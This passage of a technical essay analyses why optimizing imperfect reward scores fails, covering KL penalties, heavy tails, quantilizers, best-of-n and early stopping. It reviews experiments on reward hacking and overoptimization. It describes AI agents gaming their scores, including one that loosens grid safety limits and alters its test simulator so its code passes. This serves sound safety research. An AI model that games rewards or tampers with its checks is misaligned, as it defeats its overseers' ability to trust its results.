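A KL penalty can also fail without anyone adding heavy tails. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training a language model on another model's ratings, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Exploitation of the ratings was similar at every weight, as measured by a stronger judge.

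### Is real error heavy-tailed and independent of value?

Kwa's post gives several reasons to expect heavy-tailed error. Heavy tails are common in hydrology, sensor errors and financial returns. Agents that exploit flaws in a physics simulator can reach values thousands of times higher than normal. If a person or a model gives ratings on an unbounded scale, an AI might manipulate the rater into giving an enormous rating. An agent that maximizes its expected wealth might pursue a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation, neither of which would benefit its owners proportionately.

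Current reward models provide some evidence against this kind of failure. The ones Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, and Zhang and colleagues report the same of widely used open models on ordinary prompts. But the post's examples mostly concern agents whose scores depend on events in the world, and we can learn little about those cases from how a reward model behaves on ordinary text.

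One commenter expected V and X to be extremely, and about equally, heavy-tailed. Kwa replied that a small KL divergence would then permit almost anything, including infinite value with infinitely negative error. Predicting the outcome would require knowing how V and X are related and having a different model of how the policy is selected. The commenter concluded that without independence we can predict effectively nothing, and that the result might be catastrophic, harmless or even good. That conclusion is too strong if V is light-tailed, because a small divergence then keeps the average V near the base policy's level however V and X are related.

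Kwa still expected the error to have the heavier tail, because Goodhart's law is common and systems that exploit how they are scored often get very high scores. But Kwa thought the error might be smaller than V if developers kept updating the reward model and it were as capable as the policy.

Kwa and colleagues accept that V and X are probably not independent in practice. This weakens their theorem for light tails but not the one for heavy tails, which doesn't need independence. They think dependence explains why other researchers have seen V fall during training on reward models, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues examined look light-tailed. A policy that pursues error may produce features that people actively dislike. If this explanation is right, heavy tails are not the main problem for today's language models, and the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on imperfect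 rewards has worked as well as it has.

### What a bounded score changes

If the score is bounded, Z is finite and a best policy exists at every β. The proof-based designs meet this condition because their expected utility lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, the average score can rise by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise it by at most about 0.009.

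But the same failure can occur up to the bound. Suppose designers cap the power-law score at 10^6. The example policy still gains about 10 points while departing from the base policy by 0.00015 nats. Dividing every score by 10^6 puts them all between 0 and 1, and if β shrinks by the same factor, training favours the same policies. The example policy now gains only 0.00001, but the base policy averages 0.000002, so the example policy's average is still six times as high. The risk of failure depends on how far the bound lies above ordinary scores.

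A tight bound on the reward can introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward, the agent has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

The score is bounded most tightly when it is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The best policy then multiplies the probability of every passing plan by the same factor, so it keeps the base policy's proportions among them. In the example with a million plans, 1 percent of the passing plans are flawed, and the best policy keeps that share.

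Training may not keep it there, because a change that makes one plan more likely also affects similar plans. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training on a pass/fail verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. It models training as a smooth climb towards a higher pass rate. Incorrect answers make up a growing share of the accepted answers if the changes that raise the pass rate favour them over correct ones. The larger that share already is, the more it contributes to its own growth, other things being equal.

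Moya and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only the policy and the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. If the correct and incorrect accepted answers were swapped, the training record would be the same, so a correction that helps in one case would do harm in the other. The proof covers a KL penalty too, but it rules out only a guarantee that holds in every possible case. A penalty may still help if developers have good reason to trust the base policy.

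The base policy is often only a model of the people the designers trust. If engineers never close every road to the hospital, but a model of their schedules does so once in 10,000 times, a planner that closes them all equally often has no divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the engineers.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how far a planner could depart from normal behaviour under such a penalty, even when its utility lies between 0 and 1. The base policy is an idealized imitator that considers every program consistent with what trusted humans have done, and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program copies the humans until some simple event happens for the first time, and then maximizes the score. The data can't count against this program, because the event has never happened. If the extra instructions take 100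 bits, a policy that follows the program diverges from the base policy by at most about 69 nats over its whole lifetime, however safely the humans behaved. More data helps very little, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to play a teacher, with a score between 0 and 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. They allowed it a total divergence from the base policy of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The model learned to often say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the divergence came early, when the model switched to silence, and staying silent after that added little. Another language model preferred the base policy's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's models are too weak to test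 the theorem itself, and silence is far from catastrophic, but capping the score at 1 did not prevent it.

Penalizing each action separately can also miss the combined effect of a series of actions. *Correlated Proxies* describes a simulation of diabetes treatment in which a policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy because it is scored partly on the cost of insulin. Its choice at each step stays close to the base policy's, but the patients' typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

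## Limits on search that do carry guarantees

A KL penalty can fail because it averages the logarithms of probability ratios, so a plan with a very large ratio adds little to the penalty if the policy seldom chooses it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor of MIRI published a design that limits the ratios themselves. Her quantilizer ranks plans by formal score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, keeping the plans' relative probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer for road repairs would pick a random schedule from the best-scoring tenth of those the engineers normally draw up.

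### The bound on harm

Let Q(x) be the probability of plan x under the base distribution and P(x) its probability under the quantilizer. For plans in the top fraction, P(x) = Q(x)/q. For the rest, P(x) = 0. (A plan that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) So P(x) is never more than Q(x)/q. Now let c(x) be any measure of harm that is never negative, such as how much worse a plan is than doing nothing. It follows that

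Σ P(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ Q(x)c(x).

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The designers don't have to know what the harm is, because the proof requires only that c is never negative.

Taylor also showed that no rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. Suppose a rule keeps expected harm within 1/q times the base level for every possible measure of harm. Such a measure could treat any single plan as the only harmful one, so the rule can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. To maximize expected score within that limit, the rule must give each plan the most probability allowed, starting with the highest-scoring, until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

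### Thresholds as quantilizers

A random draw from the plans with U ≥ t is a quantilizer whose q is the share of the base distribution that passes. In the earlier example, 10,000 of the million plans pass, so q is 0.01. If the plans that fail are harmless, the expected harm under the base distribution is also 0.01, since only 100 plans are flawed and each does 100 points of harm. Dividing this by q gives a bound of 0.01/0.01 = 1 on the expected harm of a random passing plan. The actual expected harm equals the bound because all 100 flawed plans are among the 10,000 that pass.

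If the criterion requires a proof, the passing set may leave out high-scoring plans whose scores nobody can prove. Drawing from that set is then not strictly quantilization, but the bound still holds, because drawing from any set that makes up a fraction q of the base distribution multiplies each plan's probability by at most 1/q.

An optimizing suggester removes this protection. If it always returns one flawed plan, that plan becomes a million times as likely as before. The expected harm is then 100, and the only remaining bound on it is a million times 0.01, or 10,000.

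Designers can limit the expected harm from an untrusted suggester by drawing n plans from the base distribution Q themselves and letting the suggester pick one. The chance that plan x is among the n is at most nQ(x), so the expected harm is at most n times the base level, even if the suggester always picks the worst of the n plans. With 50 plans, the expected harm in the example is at most 0.5 points.

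Limiting the number of draws also helps when designers don't know how many plans pass. If only one plan in a billion reaches the threshold, 1/q is a billion and the bound is useless. But a planner that tries at most 50 schedules, and does nothing if none passes, causes at most 50 times the base harm, however rare passing plans are.

A related result doesn't need a trusted base distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees the wrong reward in some states. The agent chooses at random among the N states whose observed reward is at least δ. If m of these are corrupt and have zero true reward, the agent's average true reward is at least (1 − m/N)δ. With δ = 0.8 and 100 corrupt states among the 10,000 that meet the threshold, the guaranteed average is 0.792. If raising δ to 0.99 leaves only 200 states, 100 of them corrupt, the guarantee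 falls to 0.495. The designers need some idea of how many states are corrupt, and the result assumes that a corrupt state is at worst worthless, which rules out catastrophes.

### What the bound needs

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. Ordinary human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but its expected harm may not be small. Suppose that, through long chains of consequences that U ignores, half of the engineers' schedules are worth 1,000 points and half are worth −1,000. The engineers' expected harm is then 500, even though they look harmless because their schedules are worth zero on average. A 0.1-quantilizer could pick only bad schedules if those happened to score highest on U. MIRI reports that Taylor identified this weakness, along with poor behaviour in repeated games.

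To illustrate the repetition problem, suppose six roads lead to the hospital, and the engineers close each one in 10 percent of months, independently of the others. They therefore close all six in one month per million. If a 0.1-quantilizer decides separately about each road, and closing a road scores higher than leaving it open, it closes all six every month. Each closure becomes ten times likelier, but closing all six together becomes a million times likelier.

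A 0.1-quantilizer that chose the whole month's plan in one draw would close all six roads at most once in 100,000 months. This protection greatly reduces performance when there are many decisions, because a tenfold limit spread evenly over 100 decisions lets each choice become only about 2.3 percent more likely than before. Designers could quantilize each decision separately if the total harm were the sum of the harms from each decision, but the six closures block ambulances only in combination.

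The guarantee also requires a quantilizer to choose among high-scoring plans in the same proportions as the base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer can do this by drawing a few thousand plans and picking at random from the best hundredth, but sampling this way is impractical when q is one in a billion. Searching directly for high-scoring plans is faster, but nothing ensures that it preserves those proportions.

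*Embedded Agency* adds that quantilizers probably don't tile, because a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successor a quantilizer. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will seldom hand its decisions to a maximizer if the base distribution seldom does. These claims are compatible. A quantilizer builds a maximizer at most 1/q times as often as the people it is based on, but this bound offers little protection if those people are engineers who use optimization software every day.

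The strongest objection is that the guarantee weakens when designers want something new. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1 percent of plans average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a billion plans is about 6 above it. To get a plan that good, designers would have to accept a bound on harm of roughly a billion times the base harm.

### How small should q be?

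*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) turns the bound on harm into a bound on intended value, V. Let k be the average error of the score, U − V, under the base distribution. If U is never less than V, a quantilizer's average V is at least its average U minus k/q, and no other way of sampling from the base distribution has a better guarantee under the same limit on probability ratios.

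Suppose the base scores have the power-law tail Pr(U > s) = s^−2 for s ≥ 1, and k is 0.1. The average score in the top fraction q is then 2/√q.

| q | Average score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.0025 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 63 | 100 | −37 |

The best choice of q is 0.01. Reducing it to a quarter of that doubles the score but eliminates the guarantee. *Embedded Agency* describes this danger as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designers turn it, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The designers need to know k to set q well. If k were really 0.2, the guarantee at q = 0.01 would be zero.

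Carey also proves that if the score can both overstate and understate value without limit, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. Enormous overestimates and underestimates may cancel out to give a small average error, and selection can keep only the overestimates. Quantilizing has a guarantee again if k is the average size of the overestimates, with every understated plan counted as zero. If overestimates can never exceed some amount c, the designers do better than quantilizing either by imitating or by taking the highest-scoring plan, which is worth at least its score minus c.

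Some compromises have no guarantee either. For example, an agent might add a typicality bonus to each plan's score and choose the plan with the highest total. It would still choose a single plan, and if there are very many plans, even a typical one has a tiny base probability. An error confined to that plan could therefore be huge without noticeably raising k.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading scores. In the first, a car has to climb out of a valley, but it scores points for being far to the right. In the second, a simulated robot has to hop forward, but it scores points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player earns the game's normal score, but the designers don't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human play.

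Agents trained to maximize the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. The 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat imitation of all the recorded play at hopping. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory gave them a guarantee. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the top 1 percent of 380 pinball games is about four games.

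### Capping ratios instead of averaging their logarithms

The policy that defeated the KL penalty made outputs scoring above a million ten million times more likely, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Under a ratio cap of 10, a policy could raise the frequency of those outputs from one in 10^12 to at most one in 10^11. If each were a disaster worth −10^8 points, the expected loss would be at most 0.001 points, compared with 1,000 under the KL penalty. The cap would also limit the average score to 6.3, whereas the KL penalty allowed it to grow without bound.

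A ratio cap is the extreme case of a limit on Rényi divergence, the alternative that Zhang and colleagues tested. Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, α. As α falls to 1 it becomes KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a Rényi limit. Unless the limit is so loose that the policy can return only top-scoring outputs, the policy rules out every output that scores below some cut-off τ and multiplies the probability of the others by a factor proportional to

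(U − τ)^(1/(α−1)).

For α = 2, this factor grows in proportion to the score above the cut-off. For very large α, the exponent is close to zero, so all outputs above the cut-off get nearly the same factor and the policy is nearly a quantilizer.

Limits on divergences of intermediate order give partial protection. For a score with tail s^−2, a limit of any order below 2 fails in the same way as a limit on KL divergence, because a policy can raise its average score by a fixed amount by choosing ever rarer outputs while the divergence shrinks to zero. A ratio cap works for every score with a finite mean.

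Zhang and colleagues also tested Rényi limits against a direct attack on a reward model. They trained a language model to produce sequences of tokens (units of text) and fed these straight into the reward model without the user's prompt. Such outputs can be nonsense and still earn very high scores. With a KL penalty, the attacked model's score kept rising while a separate reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the separate rating levelled off. This shows that the penalty kept two imperfect scores in agreement, which is weaker evidence than human judgments of the text would have been.

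### Best-of-n with heavy tails

Best-of-n returns one of n draws from the base distribution, so it also makes no output more than n times as likely as it was there. Its expected harm is therefore at most n times the base level.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the average score under best-of-n. They assume that, apart from a change of scale, the score's tail is no heavier than e^(−x^θ) for some θ > 0. Values of θ below 1 allow many heavy-tailed scores, but log-normal and power-law tails are too heavy for any θ. They also assume that best-of-n affects outputs only through their scores, so outputs with the same score keep their relative proportions from the base policy. The average score then grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), and the Rényi divergence from the base policy is at most log n. They conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe failure possible with a KL penalty.

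Power-law tails make the score grow faster, but don't remove the limit. If the probability of scoring above s is s^−2, the best of 100 outputs scores about 18 on average and the best of 10,000 scores about 177, because the average grows roughly as the square root of the number of outputs.

All of these results concern the formal score. If V is standard normal and independent errors follow the same power law, the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans has an average V of about 0.03, compared with 0 for a random plan. Smaller values of n do better, for the same reason that moderate thresholds do. Best-of-n can therefore satisfy its guarantee while barely improving V.

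### How much a score must specify

Designers wouldn't need to limit the search if the score said enough about what they value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* estimates how much would be enough. It models an agent that understands its environment and maximizes its expected score, while the designers' true values for outcomes lie between −1 and 1. To keep the average true value at or above a safety level v, the score must carry at least

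(1/p) · D(v‖b)

bits of information about the true values. D(v‖b) is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability b. The quantity b is roughly the true value an agent would produce by maximizing a goal unrelated to the designers' own. (More exactly, it is the average plus half a standard deviation.) The quantity p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

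D(v‖b) is large when safe outcomes are rare, because the score must then distinguish them from many others. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach the highest-scoring outcome, so the score must also identify safe alternatives.

The paper's main example is an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its score counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get even one software change accepted. The paper supposes that describing one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that the score would need a list of millions or billions of outcomes.

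This estimate is the weakest part of the argument, because the bound counts only the bits needed to tell safe outcomes from unsafe ones, not the bits needed to describe an outcome in full. With v = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = 10⁻⁹, D(v‖b) is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The bound reaches billions of terabytes only if safe outcomes are so rare that finding one takes terabytes of information.

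The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A second version divides outcomes into known clusters, with equal values inside each cluster and unrelated values between clusters. The paper argues that this hardly lowers the requirement if the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a cluster or none. But human values have patterns that extend much further than these clusters. Someone who objects to one city losing power will object to others losing it too, and a short rule can express that.

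The agent with limited capabilities described earlier can benefit from a score U that carries very few bits. It maximizes λ · E[U] minus its KL divergence from a random choice among the policies that would be best for an agent with no knowledge of its environment. The result requires those policies to sometimes differ in true value V. When λ is small, the improvement in V is about λ times the covariance between U and V under the random choice, so even a slight positive correlation helps a little. Heavy tails can't invalidate this result, because it assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes.

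A small λ brings only a small gain. The theorem also doesn't show how large λ can safely be, so designers face the same problem as in choosing q. The paper suggests that agents might instead keep learning what people want while they act, so designers wouldn't have to specify everything in advance.

The bound on bits covers only agents that maximize. A random draw from the passing set can do well even when the score is flawed, as the average of 8.9 in the million-plan example shows.

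### Aiming for a range

A threshold sets no upper limit on the score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for a target range instead. The designers choose several measures of an outcome and specify which combinations of totals they would accept, called the aspiration set. The agent picks a policy whose expected totals fall within this set, using performance and safety criteria to choose among qualifying policies. It never combines the measures into one number, so if ambulance access is one of them, extra asphalt can't make up for losing it.

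The simplest version has one measure and one target value. At each step the agent finds one action that would leave it at or below the target on average and another that would leave it at or above. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the overall average equal the target. For example, an agent that wants an expected 4.5 apples, and can buy either three or six, tosses a fair coin. If the agent's model is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest averages it could achieve, it meets the target exactly on average.

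An upper limit helps when errors inflate scores. In one variant of the million-plan example, all 100 flawed plans but only 900 sound ones pass a higher threshold. Accepting only plans that score between the two thresholds leaves 9,000 sound plans and no flawed ones. An upper limit also rejects a successor that maximizes the score, if that successor would exceed the limit. However, the agent rejects good plans too. With a range of 20 to 30 kilometres, it rejects an excellent plan for 35 kilometres.

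Researchers working on these designs simulated two cases in which an agent relies on a faulty estimate of what people want. In one, the agent divides a household's budget among several goods but misjudges how much the household values each. With moderate errors, the budgets the agent ranked highest were also the best on average. With much larger errors, the quality of the budgets rose until about the 95th percentile of the agent's ranking and then fell sharply, so a budget at that percentile was better than the top one.

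In the other simulation, the agent inferred people's preferences from a slightly unreliable ranking of 20 examples, then ranked 1,000 new states. The state it ranked first was among the worst fifth in about a quarter of 100 runs, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. In another quarter or so, it was among the best tenth, so the agent's choices were riskier than random ones but not uniformly worse. These results support avoiding the very top of a faulty ranking when errors are large. Neither simulation included an aspiration-based agent, so the results don't show whether one would avoid harm.

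The main objection, that a target for an average allows terrible mixtures, also applied to satisficing. An agent that has to restore the pre-industrial climate could meet a target for average temperature by randomizing between an ice age and runaway warming. Designers can discourage such mixtures by telling the agent to prefer policies with less variable results, but neither this preference nor an upper limit of 30 rules out the hospital plan.

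### Proving a cautious lower bound

Designers could also change the theorem the suggester must prove. They could write down several candidate versions of the intended value, V₁ to Vₘ, and require a proof that the plan's expected value is at least t under every candidate. If the true V is among the candidates, any plan with a valid proof has an expected V of at least t, even if a hostile suggester chose it.

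Suppose three candidates give the night-shift plan scores of 18, 15 and 12, and at least one gives the hospital plan −40. With a threshold of 10, only the night-shift plan passes. But if the designers add a fourth candidate that puts great weight on undisturbed sleep and scores the night-shift plan at −5, that plan fails too. As the designers add more candidates, fewer plans pass, and eventually the agent may have only its fallback policy left.

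A short list of candidates doesn't solve the original problem. If none of them includes damage to water mains, a plan that floods the city can satisfy them all, and a strong search may find it. The list must contain the true V, or at least a candidate that never gives a plan a higher score than V does.

To avoid listing candidates one by one, designers could admit every V that the score overstates by at most k on average under the base distribution. This rule is extremely cautious about individual plans. If a plan has a base probability of one in a million, the score could overstate its value by as much as a million times k, so hardly any unusual plan would pass.

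A randomized policy can still pass. Suppose the suggester proposes a policy P and proves that P(x) ≤ Q(x)/q for every plan, and that P's average score is at least t + k/q. The average error under P is at most k/q, so

E[V] = E[U] − E[X] ≥ t.

A quantilizer is the policy with the highest guarantee of this kind. With the power-law scores in the table above, it can guarantee an average V of up to 10. A trusted component must make the random draw, because a suggester that made it could choose the plan itself.

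Unlike the original target theorem, this one establishes something about V, but only if the designers are right about k. They can't derive k from the definition of U, and tests on ordinary schedules reveal little about rare errors. A single one-in-a-million schedule whose score is a million points too high would add 1 to k and reduce the guarantee at q = 0.01 from 10 to −90.

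## Controlled experiments on optimizing imperfect scores

Designers need a way to measure V to find out how large a score's errors can get. In experiments, they can choose a stand-in for V, such as a second reward model or a larger set of tests, and run a search on a worse score. Most of these experiments maximize the score, so they provide only indirect evidence about thresholds. A few fix the pass mark and vary the search.

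### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues had no stand-in for V, so they measured the tail of the score U and inferred what they could about the error. They tested two open reward models, a small one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

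On Llama's texts, Starling's scores were close to normal, with the longer tail on the low side. The Hill estimator, which settles near a fixed value if a distribution has a power-law tail, didn't settle. The small model's scores for random tokens also looked normal, but Starling's were harder to interpret because one outlier was a possible sign of a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give that result less weight because a chat model is a more reasonable base policy than one that outputs random tokens.

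Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also searched for extreme outputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for attacking language models that uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap. After 1,000 rounds, the best text scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's usual output. Llama would write that text about once in 10^582 attempts. A policy that returned it 1 percent of the time would gain only 0.019 points (the paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its own subtraction) at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A policy with the same divergence could gain far more by returning only texts from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own outputs. If the tail were heavy enough, returning rare extreme outputs would raise the score with less divergence.

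These results are consistent with light tails, but they can't rule out a heavy tail that appears only in very rare outputs. If one Llama text in 100,000 had an enormous score, a sample of 16,000 would miss it about 85 percent of the time. The policy described earlier that defeated the KL penalty relied on outputs that the base policy produces once in 10^12 samples, which no feasible sample would reveal. The gradient search reaches much further into the tail, but it can get stuck, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find high scores that theirs missed. A light-tailed U also doesn't imply a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in V and X could cancel, though Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely.

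### How often value rises and then falls

In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), which set the pattern for later experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on the judgments of a "gold standard" reward function, which stood in for V, and then optimized a language model against them. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) summarize the result in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*: the gold-standard score rose and then fell, and the effect was weaker with larger reward models and more training data. If errors had been light-tailed and independent of V, stronger optimization would have kept raising V. Besides the dependence between error and value discussed earlier, Kwa and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the fall. Open reward models may have heavy tails that their search missed, or the reward models in the 2023 experiment may have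 had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same curve in small simulated worlds. These were grids that an agent has to cross, some with a cliff edge, as well as random networks of states and branching trees. In each world they drew a true reward at random to serve as V. They then blended it in varying proportions with a second, unrelated reward to get ten scores, some close to V and others far from it, and optimized a policy for each score at 27 strengths. V dropped under stronger optimization in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases.

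That figure counts a drop of any size. It also describes an artificial population of scores, since designers don't choose scores by mixing in random numbers. A designer's omissions may be systematically worse than random ones, for instance if people tend to forget to score the things that are easiest to sacrifice. The experiment does show that the curve can occur without a language model or a learned reward.

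The explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. U and V each have a direction of steepest increase in the space of these frequencies, and the space has flat walls because taking one action more often means taking others less often. An optimizer that starts in the interior moves in U's direction, and if that is less than 90 degrees from V's, V rises too. When the optimizer meets a wall, it has to slide along it, and the new direction may lower V. Each additional wall turns the path further from U's original direction, so a drop in V becomes more likely as optimization continues.

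This leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers know that V's direction is at most θ degrees from U's. A step within 90 − θ degrees of U's direction is then within 90 degrees of V's and can't lower V. With θ = 30, the optimizer may continue until raising U requires a step more than 60 degrees from U's direction. The rule depends on how much the score rises for each unit of change in behaviour, not on its level, so a threshold of 20 kilometres could fall on either side of the stopping point.

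In the simulations, the rule prevented every drop. However, it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world, because it guards against every possible V within θ degrees, and most of them would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small. If the designers set θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case they do as badly as if they had never stopped. They must also run the optimization themselves, so they can't use the rule when an untrusted suggester runs it.

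### Does value turn only once?

The early-stopping rule assumes little about how V behaves later. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that, under best-of-n, the average V either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If so, designers could find the best n by locating a single peak.

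They replace each output's score with its percentile u among the base policy's outputs, written as a number between 0 and 1. Best-of-n then returns an output at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1). If r(u) is the intended value of an output at that percentile, the average V is

f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The theorem treats n as continuous and assumes that V is bounded. It also requires that a larger n always shift probability towards higher percentiles in a regular way, which is true of best-of-n.

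The proof starts from the slope of f, which is the average of r(u) · (1/n + ln u) under best-of-n. The factor in parentheses is negative for low u and positive for high u, and r(u) is never negative, so the product changes sign at most once. Khalaf and colleagues then apply Karlin's theorem that averaging over a family of distributions like this one can't add sign changes. But that theorem is for a function that doesn't depend on n, and this product does.

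The conclusion is false as stated. Suppose outputs are worth 1 if they lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and 0 otherwise. The average V is 0.41 for a single draw and 0.63 for the best of 3. It falls to 0.29 for the best of 25, then climbs to 0.95 for the best of 300. A designer who stopped at the first peak would give up a third of the available value. Other arrangements would be more dangerous because V would recover from one fall and then have a worse one.

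The claim does hold for best-of-n if r(u) has a single peak, because Karlin's theorem then applies to r(u) minus any constant, and this difference doesn't involve n. Whether r(u) has a single peak depends on the score, so designers would have to check it.

The paper's own illustration satisfies this condition. There r(u) is proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), scaled so that outputs at its peak, near the 92nd percentile, are worth 1. The outputs with the very highest scores are worth almost nothing. The same function can be used to compare best-of-n with a random draw from the outputs above a threshold:

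| How the output is chosen | Average V |
|---|---|
| One random output | 0.19 |
| Best of 12 | 0.68 |
| Best of 80 | 0.32 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Random draw from the top 50% | 0.37 |
| Random draw from the top 13.5% | 0.80 |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 0.16 |

The best threshold beats best-of-n at every n, because a random draw from the outputs that pass avoids concentrating on the worthless ones at the top. But a threshold that admits only the top 1 percent does slightly worse than no selection. When r(u) has a single peak, the average for a random draw also changes direction at most once as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold too far has much the same effect as drawing too many samples in best-of-n.

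### Testing the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues tested their theory on language models in two ways. In the first, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as V. They set U equal to V for most summaries but reversed the relationship among the best 5 to 20 percent, so that better summaries there got a lower U. They then selected the summary with the highest U from samples of up to 1,000. As the samples grew, their measure of success, the chance of beating a random summary by at least 10 percent, rose and then fell.

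A fall was almost certain because the flaw was built into the top of the scale. The result for a softer selection rule is more informative. This rule picks one of the n draws at random, with probability proportional to e^(λU). When λ was well chosen and the flaw was confined to the top 5 percent, the rule did about 10 percent better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

In the other test, the flaws came from training. The established reward model AlpacaRM stood in for V. Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its preferences, sometimes with noise in 25 percent of the labels. Each small model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, V rose and then fell as n grew. In others, selecting for higher U lowered V from the start, so the best policy was to return an ordinary response without selecting.

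Where there was a peak, the HedgeTune algorithm could find the best n or λ. It needs a sample of outputs with both U and V measured, which designers might get from a more expensive reward model. This is practical for ordinary flaws, but a sample of 12,600 will almost certainly miss a flaw that affects one response in a million. AlpacaRM is also an imperfect guide to what people want, so the experiment measures agreement between two reward models.

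### Searching until something passes

A few experiments examine imperfect verifiers, which *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes as "largely absent from the literature" on how extra computation improves a model's answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The pass mark was each problem's original tests, and a much more extensive set, hidden from the search, stood in for V. They generated 50 programs per MBPP problem and at least 200 per HumanEval problem from each model, and asked what would happen if a system kept sampling until a program passed the original tests.

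Some programs that passed the tests were wrong, and this was more common among weaker models' passing programs. Resampling doesn't remove these errors, so if a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't catch up even with unlimited computation. This was true of several models compared with GPT-4o. A subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. In one, a program that should have kept only the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

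Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. When the penalty was 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. When the penalty was low, the best limit varied a good deal between models, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

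More attempts can do harm, even though each attempt is independent of the last, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 50 percent chance of a correct program on each attempt, and half are hard, with a chance of 0.1 percent. On both kinds, 1 percent of attempts produce a wrong program that passes. The share of passing programs that are wrong rises from about 4 percent with one attempt to 44 percent with a limit of 200, because nearly all the later attempts go to hard problems, where an attempt is ten times more likely to produce a wrong program that passes than a correct one. With a penalty of 4, the average reward peaks at 0.35 with a limit of four attempts and falls to −1.13 with a limit of 200.

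A plan that the road planner finds only after a long search therefore deserves more suspicion than one found immediately, though the verifier can't distinguish between them.

The wrong programs also followed instructions about naming and comments less often than correct programs did, across all the models and measures tested. So the error in the pass mark was related to qualities that neither set of tests measured, which is further evidence against treating error as independent noise.

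### Stronger generators against the same pass mark

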